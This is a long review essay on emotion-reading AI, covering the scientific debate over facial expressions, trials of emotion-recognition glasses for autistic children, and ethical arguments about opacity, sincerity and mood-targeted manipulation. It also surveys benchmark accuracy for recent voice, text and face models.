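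Two later studies addressed parts of the criticism. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) used raters from six countries instead of one. The 5,833 participants imitated the faces in 4,659 photographs and rated, in their own languages, how far each expression conveyed each of 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network found 28 dimensions of expression in the results, 21 of which had very similar meanings across the countries. The dimensions still describe meanings that people attribute to faces.

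*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring felt emotion, because its participants reported their own feelings as they watched videos. Their reports varied along 21 dimensions, and their facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them. This is better evidence for Cowen's side than the six million videos. But the study also found massive individual differences in experience, and with tens of thousands of recorded reactions, researchers can detect a link too weak to be much use in judging what one person feels at a given moment.

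### Keltner's answer to Barrett

Dacher Keltner, the Berkeley psychologist who supervised Cowen's doctorate, had been arguing with Barrett for years before her 2019 review. When she criticised the idea of universal expressions in *The New York Times*, Keltner and Paul Ekman replied in HuffPost that Darwin never made the claim she was attacking. Darwin held that a specific set of expressions was universal, so expressions outside that set can vary between cultures without refuting him. Keltner and Ekman cited nearly 200 replications in which people from different cultures matched faces to emotion words. They also cited a study by Jonathan Haidt and Keltner in which people in rural India and the United States described the faces in their own words and still largely agreed.

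That last study directly answers the complaint that the list of words produces the agreement. The other evidence in the reply now looks weaker. Keltner and Ekman pointed to more than 100 studies of spontaneous expressions and to distinct bodily changes with each face. But the pooled analyses that Barrett and colleagues later drew on found the predicted faces in only a minority of emotional episodes, and found no fixed bodily signature for any emotion.

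By 2019 Keltner was making a different argument, that a test of six emotions is not a test of facial expression in general. It appears in *Mapping the Passions*, which he, Jessica Tracy and two colleagues published alongside Barrett's review. Cowen (2019), a dissertation also titled *Mapping the passions*, gives the reasoning in detail. If an experimenter insults a volunteer who finds it funny and laughs, researchers who look only for scowls will count this as anger that didn't show on the face, although the face may have accurately shown amusement. If the volunteer instead gives an embarrassed smile, the muscle movements most resemble the textbook face for happiness, so a scheme with six categories will probably record the wrong emotion.

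Cowen estimates that the six categories capture at most 30% of the variation in the emotions people reliably report and the expressions they reliably recognise. He says the same of valence and arousal. Studies that use such coarse measures on both sides, he argues, will underestimate how closely feelings and faces go together. A standard statistical correction gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be:

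observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3 × true correlation

By this formula, even a perfect link between feeling and face would appear as a correlation of .30, which is also the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found. But nobody in the dispute thinks the link is perfect, so the correction cannot apply this simply. One problem is that it treats everything the six categories miss as random error. Cowen has a good reason to think that the older studies underestimated the link, but we cannot tell from his argument how strong it is.

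### A space of blended emotions

Cowen and Keltner want to replace the six categories of emotion with a space that has many dimensions and no sharp boundaries. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018), they separate three questions that they think earlier debates treated as one: how many kinds of emotion there are, whether they form separate clusters or blend into one another, and whether words such as "awe" describe them better than general scales such as pleasantness.

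"Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients" draws on people's reports of how 2,185 short videos made them feel. Describing those reports took at least 27 dimensions, and states such as fear and disgust shaded into each other, so a person can feel partly fear and partly surprise. The emotion words people chose largely predicted their ratings on 14 general scales, but the ratings could not predict much of what the words conveyed. If this is right, an assistant that receives only valence and arousal (how pleasant and how activated a user feels) misses a good deal. For example, it might not distinguish fear from fury, which are both unpleasant and highly activated but call for very different replies.

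The account also differs from Ekman's. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later summary of the research, presents the blends as evidence against the sharp boundaries that basic emotion theory draws between emotions, and against Barrett's view that people construct emotions from simpler ingredients.

Cowen and Keltner's count of 27 dimensions depends heavily on method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a study in which Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs, two of the paper's authors, showed people the same videos and found only three dimensions. Cowen and Keltner asked viewers to choose among 34 emotion categories and counted every dimension that was statistically reliable. Han and Adolphs collected ratings on 28 continuous scales and kept the few dimensions that explained most of the variation. If viewers consistently distinguish awe from admiration,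 Cowen and Keltner's method adds a dimension, even if the distinction explains very little of the variation in their answers.

Lin and colleagues think both choices are defensible. They suggest that the 27 dimensions reflect distinctions between people's concepts of emotion, and the three reflect most of the variation in what people experience. A company that advertises dozens of emotions may therefore be measuring distinctions that viewers make, without being able to detect dozens of different feelings in a customer.

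### Trials of emotion-reading glasses

A system that reads emotion accurately may still not help anyone, so the claim that it helps needs separate evidence. Some of the best evidence comes from Superpower Glass, software for Google's smart glasses that recognises the expressions of people an autistic child is looking at and gives the child a cue. The arrangement is unusual because the user receives the reading, so the system observes a parent to help a child who struggles to interpret the parent's face.

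The *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* followed children who had the glasses at home for 4 to 19 weeks. Their scores for social difficulties fell, they got better at recognising emotions, and 12 of the 14 families interviewed noticed more eye contact. The study had no control group. Children who kept the glasses longer did not improve significantly more, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the tool worked equally well for everyone. That result is also consistent with the improvement having another cause, such as the extra attention or familiarity with the tests.

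*Psychotherapy 2.0*, a systematic review, summarises the later randomised trial, which enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. The children with the glasses improved more on the socialisation part of the Vineland scales (p = .01). The difference was negligible on the NEPSY-II, which children take themselves (p = .93).

The review describes the first result as better recognition of emotions and faces, but the Vineland scales measure everyday social behaviour, mostly from what parents or carers report. The children may have started to engage more with other people without getting better at reading their faces. Parents who know their child was given the glasses may also be more likely to notice progress. The trial provides some evidence that the glasses help, but much weaker evidence that they do so by teaching children to recognise emotions.

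In mental health, Cohn thinks software could measure the severity of someone's depression during a clinical interview, though he does not think it could pick out depressed people on the street. It is harder to test whether emotion reading makes a support chatbot more helpful. If researchers compare a chatbot's users with people on a waiting list, any improvement might come from the advice, the daily routine or having somewhere to write. To isolate the effect of emotion reading, they would have to give both groups the same chatbot and turn off the emotional signals for one group. The Columbia voice assistant would suit such a trial, since its developers trained it to work both with and without an emotion estimate from a camera or sensor.

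### Sleepy drivers and patients in pain

A car can warn a sleepy driver without reading emotion. This is the most valuable function of driver monitoring, which is often listed among the uses of emotion-reading machines. The car has to detect eyelids that stay closed too long, a gaze that has left the road or steering that has begun to drift, and engineers can check these measurements against reaction times and lane position. If the car also displays "irritated", that label needs separate evidence, because detecting drowsiness well does not show that the car can detect irritation.

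On voice assistants, Cowen recalls that companies approached him about detecting frustration and tiredness in users' voices. A tired user might welcome shorter answers, and wrongly judging someone to be tired would do little harm. But calling a user frustrated is a claim about how they feel towards something, and a wrong guess can be insulting.

The value of pain detection, one of the medical uses Cowen hopes for, is harder to judge. Most patients can tell a nurse when they are in pain. The software would be most useful for those who cannot speak, such as babies or people under sedation, but these patients cannot tell anyone whether its results are right.

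### Doctors and therapists also read without being read

None of these uses removes the emotional asymmetry, and supporters do not think every use is acceptable. According to ACM, the computing society, Picard's research group has opposed from the start reading people's emotional states without their consent. Cowen wants such systems to aim for users' long-term well-being rather than engagement, and to act as though people's feelings matter without having feelings of their own, according to TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*. He also founded a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, which drew up rules for particular uses.

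The emotional asymmetry between AI systems and their users resembles the one between psychiatrists and their patients. A psychiatrist notices a patient's flat voice, draws conclusions and may not share all of them at once. The patient learns little about the psychiatrist's mood and does not need to. If people accept this from a psychiatrist, the asymmetry cannot be wrong in itself.

But patients accept it partly because of what the psychiatrist owes them. She needs a licence, which a professional body can take away. She must keep what she learns confidential, with limited exceptions, such as a serious danger to someone's life. A patient harmed by careless treatment can sue her. Like an app's maker, she has a financial reason to keep patients coming back, but under professional codes therapists should end treatment that no longer helps.

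An app does not take on these duties by speaking gently. Its maker usually needs no licence to offer friendly conversation. Privacy and consumer law may protect the user, but the company writes its own privacy policy and can revise it, and it may try to limit its liability through its terms of service. The user's consent is also weaker than a patient's. A patient agrees to see a particular person for a purpose she understands, while someone who taps "accept" may not know that the app estimates her mood.

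Voluntary rules can fill part of the gap. TWiT notes that the Hume Initiative's guidelines apply through the terms of use for emotional AI products. Hume AI can therefore act against a developer who breaks them, but the developer's users may have no way to do so and may never learn that the rules exist.

The comparison works best when a clinician uses the software. A psychiatrist who uses a program to score a patient's voice remains responsible for what she does with the score, and she can ask the patient whether it seems right. If a company sells the same program to the public as a friend to talk to, it does not take on that responsibility unless a law or contract requires it to.

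## The view that accurate reading is the greater danger

Some critics would worry more about machines that read emotions accurately than about ones that misread them. People can dismiss a system that keeps mistaking tiredness for anger. If a system were usually right, employers would consult it, advertisers would pay for it, and a woman who told her assistant she was fine could no longer hide her humiliation. On this view, the errors that sceptics complain about give people some protection, which better engineering would remove.

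### Transparent people and opaque machines

Kumar, Aijaz and colleagues (2023), in *Opacity, Transparency, and the Ethics of Affective Computing*, describe how much a human and a machine can know about each other. In their sense, knowing a machine means knowing how it functions, while knowing a person means knowing her emotions, preferences, biases and other facts internal to her. Each is transparent to the extent that the other can know it, and otherwise opaque. Ideally, people would understand how their machines work, and the machines would not expose people's inner lives, as is nearly the case with a table clock.

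Kumar and colleagues argue that affective computing changes both sides for the worse. A system needs data about faces, voices and bodies to estimate emotions, so people become more transparent. Many current systems are also networks that even their developers cannot fully explain, so the machines become more opaque. These trends were linked from the start, because Picard wanted computers to notice frustration partly because they had become too complicated for most users to understand. Users would therefore have to reveal more about themselves to get good service from machines they understood less.

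Not every device fits the pattern. A simple microphone exposes the speaker, but anyone can understand what it does. A heart-rate monitor on its own works much like a hospital's, but once a company combines its readings with other data in a learning system, the wearer becomes more transparent and the device more opaque. Kumar and colleagues put the transparency of the user and the device on a single scale from good to bad. Two separate scales seem better, since one can change without the other, as with the microphone. A company that explained its emotion software perfectly, for example, would make the machine more transparent but leave its users just as exposed.

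Kumar and colleagues value opacity mainly because it protects autonomy. People decide what to show and to whom, and they build trust partly through those decisions. The researchers also think people need room to deal with their own feelings. A father who wants to be patient can learn something from struggling with his rising anger. If the house detected his anger early and quietly removed its cause, the evening would go more smoothly, but he would get less practice at being patient.

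### An apology to someone with a perfect emotion reader

Kumar and colleagues worry that machines will learn people's feelings, and also doubt that machines can identify them correctly. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) instead asks why anyone should restrict a system that works as intended. Her "ideal" system combines several kinds of signal, adjusts for individual and cultural differences, and reliably infers what someone feels in real time. She accepts Barrett's criticism of the theory behind many current products, and assumes only that feelings are regular enough for some future system to sort them reliably into broad categories.

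Her argument begins with the point that emotional expressions do more than reveal feelings. A fearful look alerts other people to a threat, an angry outburst signals that someone has broken a rule, and a warm smile signals willingness to cooperate. People produce many of these expressions on purpose, to suit their role and the occasion. A teacher hides her frustration to avoid discouraging a struggling student, and a worried parent speaks calmly to a frightened child.

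Prégent argues that these expressions work because other people can interpret them but cannot directly see the feelings behind them. An observer treats a calm face as evidence, so she can revise her interpretation or ask about it, and the person with the calm face keeps some control over how she interprets it. Prégent calls this uncertainty "epistemic friction".

An ideal system would remove much of the friction by reporting the feeling directly. People would trust the report because it was usually right, and they would start to judge an expression by whether it matched the feeling. A student who saw the word "frustrated" next to his teacher's patient face would benefit less from her patience. Prégent concludes that accuracy does not by itself justify using such a system, and in some settings is a reason to restrict it.

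Apology is her strongest example. Suppose a man has broken a promise to his brother. He knows he was wrong and means to make up for it, but he is still annoyed about the argument that followed. He lowers his voice, looks at his brother and says he is sorry. His brother is wearing glasses that correctly display "irritation". The brother may decide that the apology is an act and reject it.

On Prégent's account of sincerity, that would be a mistake. An apology is sincere if the speaker endorses it and stands by it over time, even if some resentment remains. People often apologise, forgive or promise to be patient before they fully feel that way, and saying so aloud gives others something to hold them to. The man's brother needs to know what he will do over the next few months, but the glasses measure only what he feels at that moment.

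Prégent argues that if people got used to such readings and learned that sincere apologies often come with irritation, a new practice might develop, but it would not serve the same purpose. If forgiveness depended on a measurement, people could no longer commit themselves to a position before they fully felt it.

This is her boldest claim, and it seems too strong. Brothers can often tell when the other is annoyed, and their apologies still work, because an apology only requires the other person to be willing to look past the irritation. A trusted display might make that harder than a private hunch does. A thought experiment cannot settle whether the display would make it impossible, because that depends on how people would behave.

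Her argument is more convincing when an institution has the readings. The brother has reasons to be generous, but a school that marked teachers down for detected frustration would be penalising them for a feeling they had handled well. Prégent gives a similar case, in which a nurse's employer judges her by her anxiety instead of by how well she reassures patients. She uses the term "affective determinism" for the general danger that people come to treat detected feelings as the authority on someone's sincerity, trustworthiness and moral standing.

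Most of her examples involve a person who sees a reading of someone else's emotions. A voice assistant that doesn't show anyone its estimate does not spoil anyone's apology, but her point about what expressions do still applies. When the woman says "I'm fine", she may be asking not to be questioned. A friend can hear the flat voice and leave the subject alone, while an assistant trained to comfort sad speakers may respond to the sadness and ignore the request.

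### What Goffman's observers could not do

The friend's restraint is an example of what the sociologist Erving Goffman called tact. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, Goffman (1959) compares social life to theatre, in which people perform for one another. He distinguishes the expressions a person gives, mostly in words, from those she gives off through her manner and behaviour. Observers use the second kind to check the first. Goffman calls this a "fundamental asymmetry", because the observer follows both kinds and the performer is presumably aware of only one.

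He gives an example from a Shetland island where he did fieldwork. A crofter's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and smiled politely while he praised them. Meanwhile she watched how quickly he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed.

Goffman thought the observer usually kept the advantage, but performers could respond. Islanders inside a dark cottage sometimes enjoyed watching a neighbour put on a sociable expression just before he reached the door. Some visitors realised this and started smiling a long way from the house. Goffman describes such exchanges as a game of concealment and discovery that could go on indefinitely. He offered his framework as a guide for further study and took some of his examples from memoirs and a novel, so the examples illustrate how such encounters can go but don't show how common they are.

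Performing is much harder when the observer is a machine. The smiling visitors knew about the dark cottage and what the people inside were looking for, but a user usually does not know which features of her voice affect the system's estimate, so she cannot sensibly control them. Kumar and colleagues describe job applicants who tried to please the software assessing them and felt they were behaving like robots. The visitor at dinner could also watch his hostess's face, but the user has nothing comparable to watch.

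Storage takes away another defence, which Goffman (1956), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, calls "audience segregation", the practice of keeping people who see us in one role apart from those who see us in another. He quotes William James on the youth who is demure with his parents and swears like a pirate with his friends. A company that recorded him in both places could combine the two audiences. Dinner guests forget most of one another's passing frowns, but a stored frown remains available to anyone who later gets access to it, and newer software can interpret it differently.

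Human audiences also help the performer by making allowances for beginners and pretending not to overhear. Goffman thinks they do this because they identify with the performer, want to avoid a scene or hope to gain something. An assistant has no embarrassment to avoid. The company that develops it could train it to accept "I'm fine" without probing, but the woman would then be relying on the company's tact.

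### Choosing the moment

A company is well placed to manipulate a user if it can estimate her mood and she knows little about its purposes. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her choice.

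Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which is hidden, from persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. Persuasion offers a person reasons she can evaluate, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. Deception counts as a kind of manipulation, because false beliefs are one hidden way to steer a decision. But a manipulator can also use a true statement, by secretly timing it for a moment of weakness. Susser and colleagues think the main harm is to autonomy, since the person acts on a plan she does not know about. That harm remains even if the choice turns out to be good for her.

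Mood matters to a manipulator because it changes. A consumer profile might suggest that a woman tends to worry about her job, while a mood estimate might suggest that she is worrying about it tonight. Suppose she would accept an expensive subscription 2% of the time on ordinary evenings and 10% of the time on evenings when she feels low, which is one evening in ten. An offer on a random evening would then succeed 2.8% of the time:

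0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

If the company could always recognise her low evenings, it could wait for one and succeed 10% of the time. Now suppose its software detects 70% of her low evenings but also flags 10% of the ordinary ones. Only about 44% of the flagged evenings would really be low, and an offer on one of them would succeed about 5.5% of the time:

0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 2% ≈ 5.5%

Greater accuracy helps, but even software whose warnings are wrong more often than right nearly doubles the company's success rate, because the company loses almost nothing from a false alarm. The percentages are invented, and only experiments can show how much mood affects such decisions.

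In 2017 an Australian newspaper, citing a leaked Facebook strategy document, reported that the company could work out when users as young as 14 felt "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure", and that advertisers could use this to target them. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tools were for targeting advertisements. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, leave open whether Facebook ever did this, but judge that the practice would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", because it would exploit individual teenagers' low moments and few of them would know why an advertisement had appeared just then.

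They take a different view of the messages Uber sent urging drivers to keep working as they tried to log off. These put pressure on drivers, but Susser and colleagues do not call them manipulative, because they were neither hidden nor closely targeted. The same messages could become manipulative, in their view, if Uber secretly timed them for when a driver was desperate, for instance with bills coming due.

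Their definition requires manipulation to be hidden, which excludes some influences that many people would call manipulative, such as an app that openly made a lonely user feel guilty for leaving. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice that reads "you are seeing this offer because you sound sad" would end it, but on Klenk's account the company might still be manipulating a user who has read the notice.

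### Which objections succeed

One objection is that people read each other's emotions all the time, and nobody thinks this is generally wrong. This defeats any claim that people have a right to hide their emotions completely. Friends and therapists often work out what someone has not told them, and most people would be lonely if they couldn't. But people normally have partial control over what they show and who sees it. The objection therefore helps to defend something like the glasses for autistic children, if the parents know about them and the glasses only give the child a passing cue. It is a much weaker defense of an employer or advertiser whose system constantly observes people, stores the results and keeps its conclusions hidden from them.

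Others object to how people use a reading rather than to the reading itself. Kumar and colleagues' own example illustrates this. They approve of a job candidate practising for interviews with MACH, an automated coach, since she gives up some opacity and gets useful feedback. They object when an employer uses the same software to judge her. The readings could be identical, so the difference must come from who receives them and for what purpose.

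Even so, Kumar and colleagues hold that a wearable device breaches a person's opacity as soon as it infers from her sweat that she is nervous, whether or not the result leaves the device. In their terms, she loses her privacy only if the result goes to someone else, such as an interviewer, without her agreement. But if she bought the device to learn when she was nervous, and only she sees the result, it is hard to say who has wronged her, so the objection succeeds for private tools of this kind.

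It is weaker at work and at school, where reading emotions can do harm before anyone acts on the result. A call-centre worker who knows that software may be scoring her voice has a reason to sound cheerful all day, even if her manager never looks at the scores. Uses can also change. Picard once imagined a computer piano teacher that would notice a pupil's frustration and help her keep going. Kumar and colleagues point out that the same ability could help sell her a subscription. She would probably find it hard to tell when the company had moved from helping her to selling to her.

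Consent is a good answer when an adult chooses an emotion-reading coach, understands what it records and can refuse without losing anything important, but it is a poor one for a job applicant. Kumar and colleagues argue that people cannot bargain as equals when they may lose work by refusing, and that many candidates do not understand the software. Prégent likewise considers individual consent insufficient in institutions with unequal power. One person's consent can also put pressure on others, because if calm applicants volunteered their readings, an employer might suspect the rest of hiding something.

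Consent is also hard to apply to manipulation, because manipulation depends on the user not noticing it. A user who accepted "personalised offers" when she installed an app may not know, months later, that tonight's offer arrived because she sounded sad. If the app told her, the influence would no longer be covert.

The strongest objection to this view is that a harmful reader can also be an inaccurate one. If the brother's glasses had been wrong about the irritation, the apology could have failed in the same way, and the man would have had to deny a feeling he never had. The display does harm because the brother believes it. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about limited systems that companies present as foolproof. They describe monitored workers who blamed missed targets on slow systems and bad data but still had to undergo "performance counseling". They call this testimonial injustice,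 which means giving someone's word less credit than it deserves.

Accuracy is not the greater danger in hiring and discipline. A more accurate system would spare some people from false accusations, although it would still intrude on them and might still penalise a teacher for frustration she had controlled. The view that accuracy is the greater danger is more plausible for covert advertising, where each improvement makes it easier to find a user's weak moments without benefiting her. It is wrong for a patient who cannot speak and whose nurse wants to know whether she is in pain, because a more accurate reading mainly helps the patient. Prégent also allows that exposing hidden malice may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings with independent accountability, and mentions border control and law enforcement as places where the idea is attractive. An inaccurate system at a border would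 expose innocent travellers without reliably finding anyone dangerous, so accuracy is a minimum condition for using the technology there.

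## How accurately current systems read people

Published accuracy figures for emotion-reading systems range from under 30% to over 90%, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model combining several kinds of signal scored 90.34% on a benchmark of basic emotions and 67.16% on one with an open vocabulary of finer emotions. On a third benchmark, the same model had the best overall results in the comparison but scored only 31.0% for recognising emotions.

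The size of the vocabulary explains some of this, but so does the ground truth, which can be an emotion a speaker performed on request, an answer the test's author chose, the label most observers gave, or what people say they felt. Most users would take "reading emotions" to mean knowing what people feel, but few tests use self-reports from the moment itself because they are hard to collect.

### Acted voices

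*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI. Speakers recorded the same short script in three emotions. The wording could plausibly fit any of the three, so the models had to rely on how it was spoken. The test has 280 clips, 40 for each of six emotions and 40 for neutral speech.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with 44.3% right. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 came last with 27.9%, and random guessing would get 14.3%.

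The models labeled 45% of all clips neutral, although only one clip in seven was. Across the six models, 36 of 240 attempts at a fearful clip were correct, so recall, the share of fearful clips labeled fearful, was 15%. The models used the "fearful" label only 46 times, so its precision, the share of those labels that were right, was 78%. A "fearful" label from one of these models is therefore probably right, at least on a test like this, but a speaker labeled neutral may well sound frightened to a person.

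It should be easier to tell only whether a speaker sounds positive, negative or neutral. When Debaupte and colleagues regrouped the labels this way, leaving out surprise, Gemini's score rose to 66.2%. However, four of the six remaining labels are negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have scored 66.7%.

The models might do better in ordinary conversation, where the words usually help. It is also unclear how well people would do on the same clips. One reviewer checked every clip but already knew the intended emotion, and Debaupte and colleagues report no scores for listeners who had to guess.

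### Written tests and photographs of eyes

Language models often do better when the evidence is in writing, although the results depend heavily on the questions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 items in English and Chinese. The best English score was 60% when a character showed an emotion openly, but no model exceeded 38% in English when the character was hiding it. GPT-5 reached 58% on hidden emotions in Chinese. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

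In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature", and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance", but the answer key lists "aversion/dissatisfaction". Some human readers might agree with the models, which is a problem for any test that allows only one right answer.

The models best at recognising emotions were not the best at responding to them. GPT-5 had the second-highest recognition and reasoning score in English but came eighth of nine in comparisons of the models' conversations. Kimi K2 came first in those comparisons despite an accuracy of only 47%. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then list solutions.

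Older models had scored much higher on older tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81% on five established tests, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. One question asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when his unpleasant supervisor leaves the workplace. Three of the five tests ask how to handle an emotion rather than which emotion someone feels.

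The right answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a model that has learned from a lot of writing about psychology has an advantage. The questions for some of these tests are also online, so the models may have seen them during training. But memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and people found them about as difficult as the originals.

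*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with people on two tests that show only a person's eyes. The original test has 36 black-and-white photographs, each with four words to choose from. A newer version has 37 colour photographs of a more racially diverse group. GPT-4o took each test 100 times. It averaged 90% on the original, against 71% for 17,680 human participants. On the newer version it averaged 83%, against 62% for 9,295 participants. At the 97th percentile of each group, its lead shrank to four or five points, and the best people outscored its best run on both tests.

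The original photographs and answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Akben and colleagues think this is unlikely for the newer test, where GPT-4o's lead over people was just as large.

People overtook GPT-4o when Akben and colleagues pooled the answers from each. They drew random groups of 5 to 90 people and took the most popular word for each photograph as the group's answer, then did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o. They estimated that groups of people got 99.8% right on the original test and groups of GPT-4o runs got 95.9%. On the newer test, the estimates were 96.0% for people and 92.4% for GPT-4o.

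Groups of people do better because their members make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of people choose the right word for a photograph and 20% choose each of the three wrong ones. Most individuals are wrong, but in a large group the right word will almost always get the most votes. Now suppose GPT-4o wrongly labels one face "jealous" in 95 runs out of 100. Taking its most common answer from 90 runs will almost always repeat the mistake, because every run uses the same network.

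If the most popular word is right for almost every photograph, as the groups' near-perfect score indicates, the test's answer key is in effect a record of popular opinion. It may be a good record, but it is not evidence of what the people in the photographs were feeling.

### What observers agree on

*EmoS* (2026) tested models on 800 samples that combine several signals. Gemini 3 matched the reference labels on 61.1% of them, and a version of Qwen 3 with extra training for the task matched 70.3%. The samples all had high-confidence labels, which probably made the test easier than everyday use.

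Software that uses only the face can misread people outside the laboratory even if it has excellent benchmark scores. DeepFace, a program for analysing faces, averaged 94% accuracy in one earlier study. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) ran it on 36 videos of people making a wooden bird feeder while a robot fetched their materials. Observers typically described the people as focused or content, but DeepFace often gave them negative labels, apparently mistaking concentration for a bad mood.

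Gemini 2.5 could use the whole scene and write a sentence about it, and it came closer than the other system to the observers' descriptions. When Hong and colleagues limited both systems to a single emotion word, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Much of Gemini's advantage therefore seems to come from describing what the person was doing.

The best evidence on natural speech comes from a competition that Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) organised and summarised in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. Teams had to assign one of eight emotion labels to each podcast clip. The test had 3,200 clips divided evenly among the labels, according to *MATER* (2025), which describes one of the entries. The winning entry, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models that analysed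 both the sound and a transcript. It labelled 43.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

They also report a macro-F1 of 0.432. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the fearful clips in VocalAffectBench, this gives 2 × 0.78 × 0.15 / (0.78 + 0.15), or about 0.25. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across all the labels, with each label counting equally. Equal weighting matters because much natural speech is neutral. If 70% of the clips from a podcast were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 over eight labels would be only about 0.10.

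In a second task, teams predicted how listeners had rated each clip from 1 to 7 for arousal, valence and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker sounds). The usual measure for this is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Here x stands for the system's ratings and y for the listeners'. Ordinary correlation measures only how closely the two rise and fall together, while CCC is also lower when the system's ratings are too high or too low overall. Suppose a system rates every clip one point too high. Its ordinary correlation is 1, but if the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, its CCC is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025) had the competition's best valence score, 0.70. Systems can therefore estimate fairly well how pleasant or unpleasant listeners will think a speaker sounds, even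 though they often get the specific emotion wrong.

The test left out clips on which listeners could not agree. The wider collection had about 20,000 of these, and the woman's "I'm fine" could easily have been one. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their models on such clips, using the split votes instead of a single answer. When they removed features of their models one at a time, removing the split votes hurt performance most, so the disagreements seem to contain useful information.

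Inoshita (2026) points out in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that adding more listeners would not remove all of the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people hear the woman's remark, and 550 choose "tired", 300 "sad" and 150 "annoyed". Asking another 1,000 would make the estimate of that split more precise, but people would still disagree. A classifier could be 99% confident, and correct, that "tired" is the most common answer, but that would not make it 99% likely that she is tired.

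Inoshita concludes that the person who has an emotion should have the final say about what it means. This conclusion also depends on Inoshita's explicit moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. The woman may be wrong about her feelings too, but unlike the listeners, she knows about the meeting with her manager.

### What people say they felt

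Hong and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions of people's emotions with the people's own accounts. Forty participants filled bags with sweets while a robot brought them the materials. The researchers had programmed the robot to stop too far away on some deliveries. Gemini received short videos of the participants and described their emotions in a sentence or two, and the participants wrote a sentence or two about what they were feeling.

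Software then turned each description into an embedding and calculated how closely the two lists of numbers matched:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists a and b point in the same direction. In the bird-feeder videos, Gemini's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to those of observers. In the delivery task, their average similarity to the participants' own descriptions was 0.693.

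A score of 0.693 does not mean that Gemini was right 69% of the time. Even poor descriptions score high on this scale. The simpler system built on DeepFace, whose outputs included "neutral person, scissors, chair", averaged 0.771 against the observers' descriptions.

Hong and colleagues think the lower score probably reflects the difference between how people look and how they feel. That is plausible, but the two scores come from different people doing different tasks, and the participants described their feelings only after each delivery. A better test would have observers and participants describe the same videos. If Gemini still agreed more with the observers, the type of task could not explain the gap.

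Some face-reading software agrees quite well with self-reports. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared the output of FaceReader, a commercial program, with self-reports from two groups of participants. For valence, the correlation was 0.87 in one group but only 0.46 in the other. For arousal, neither group showed a significant correlation. The 0.87 correlation is far above the average of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between human feelings and facial expressions. But the valence results varied so much within one study that a company cannot assume a good result will hold for its own users.

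### Strong feelings and weak bodily signals

Bodily sensors can miss even strong emotions. In *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, Argasiński (2026) put 20 volunteers in a virtual-reality rescue exercise where they had to assess people injured in a bus crash at an airport. The software staged six upsetting events, such as an explosion, a pregnant victim's miscarriage and bystanders filming on their phones, all based on incidents that paramedics and firefighters had described. Volunteers rated their feelings after each event, while inexpensive sensors recorded their skin conductance and heart activity.

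The events had strong and distinct effects on what the volunteers said they felt. The explosion mainly caused fear, the miscarriage caused sadness and guilt, and the filming caused anger without fear. Every event made the volunteers feel much worse. Using only one volunteer's emotion ratings, a simple classifier could pick the right event out of six in 35% of cases, about twice the rate of chance.

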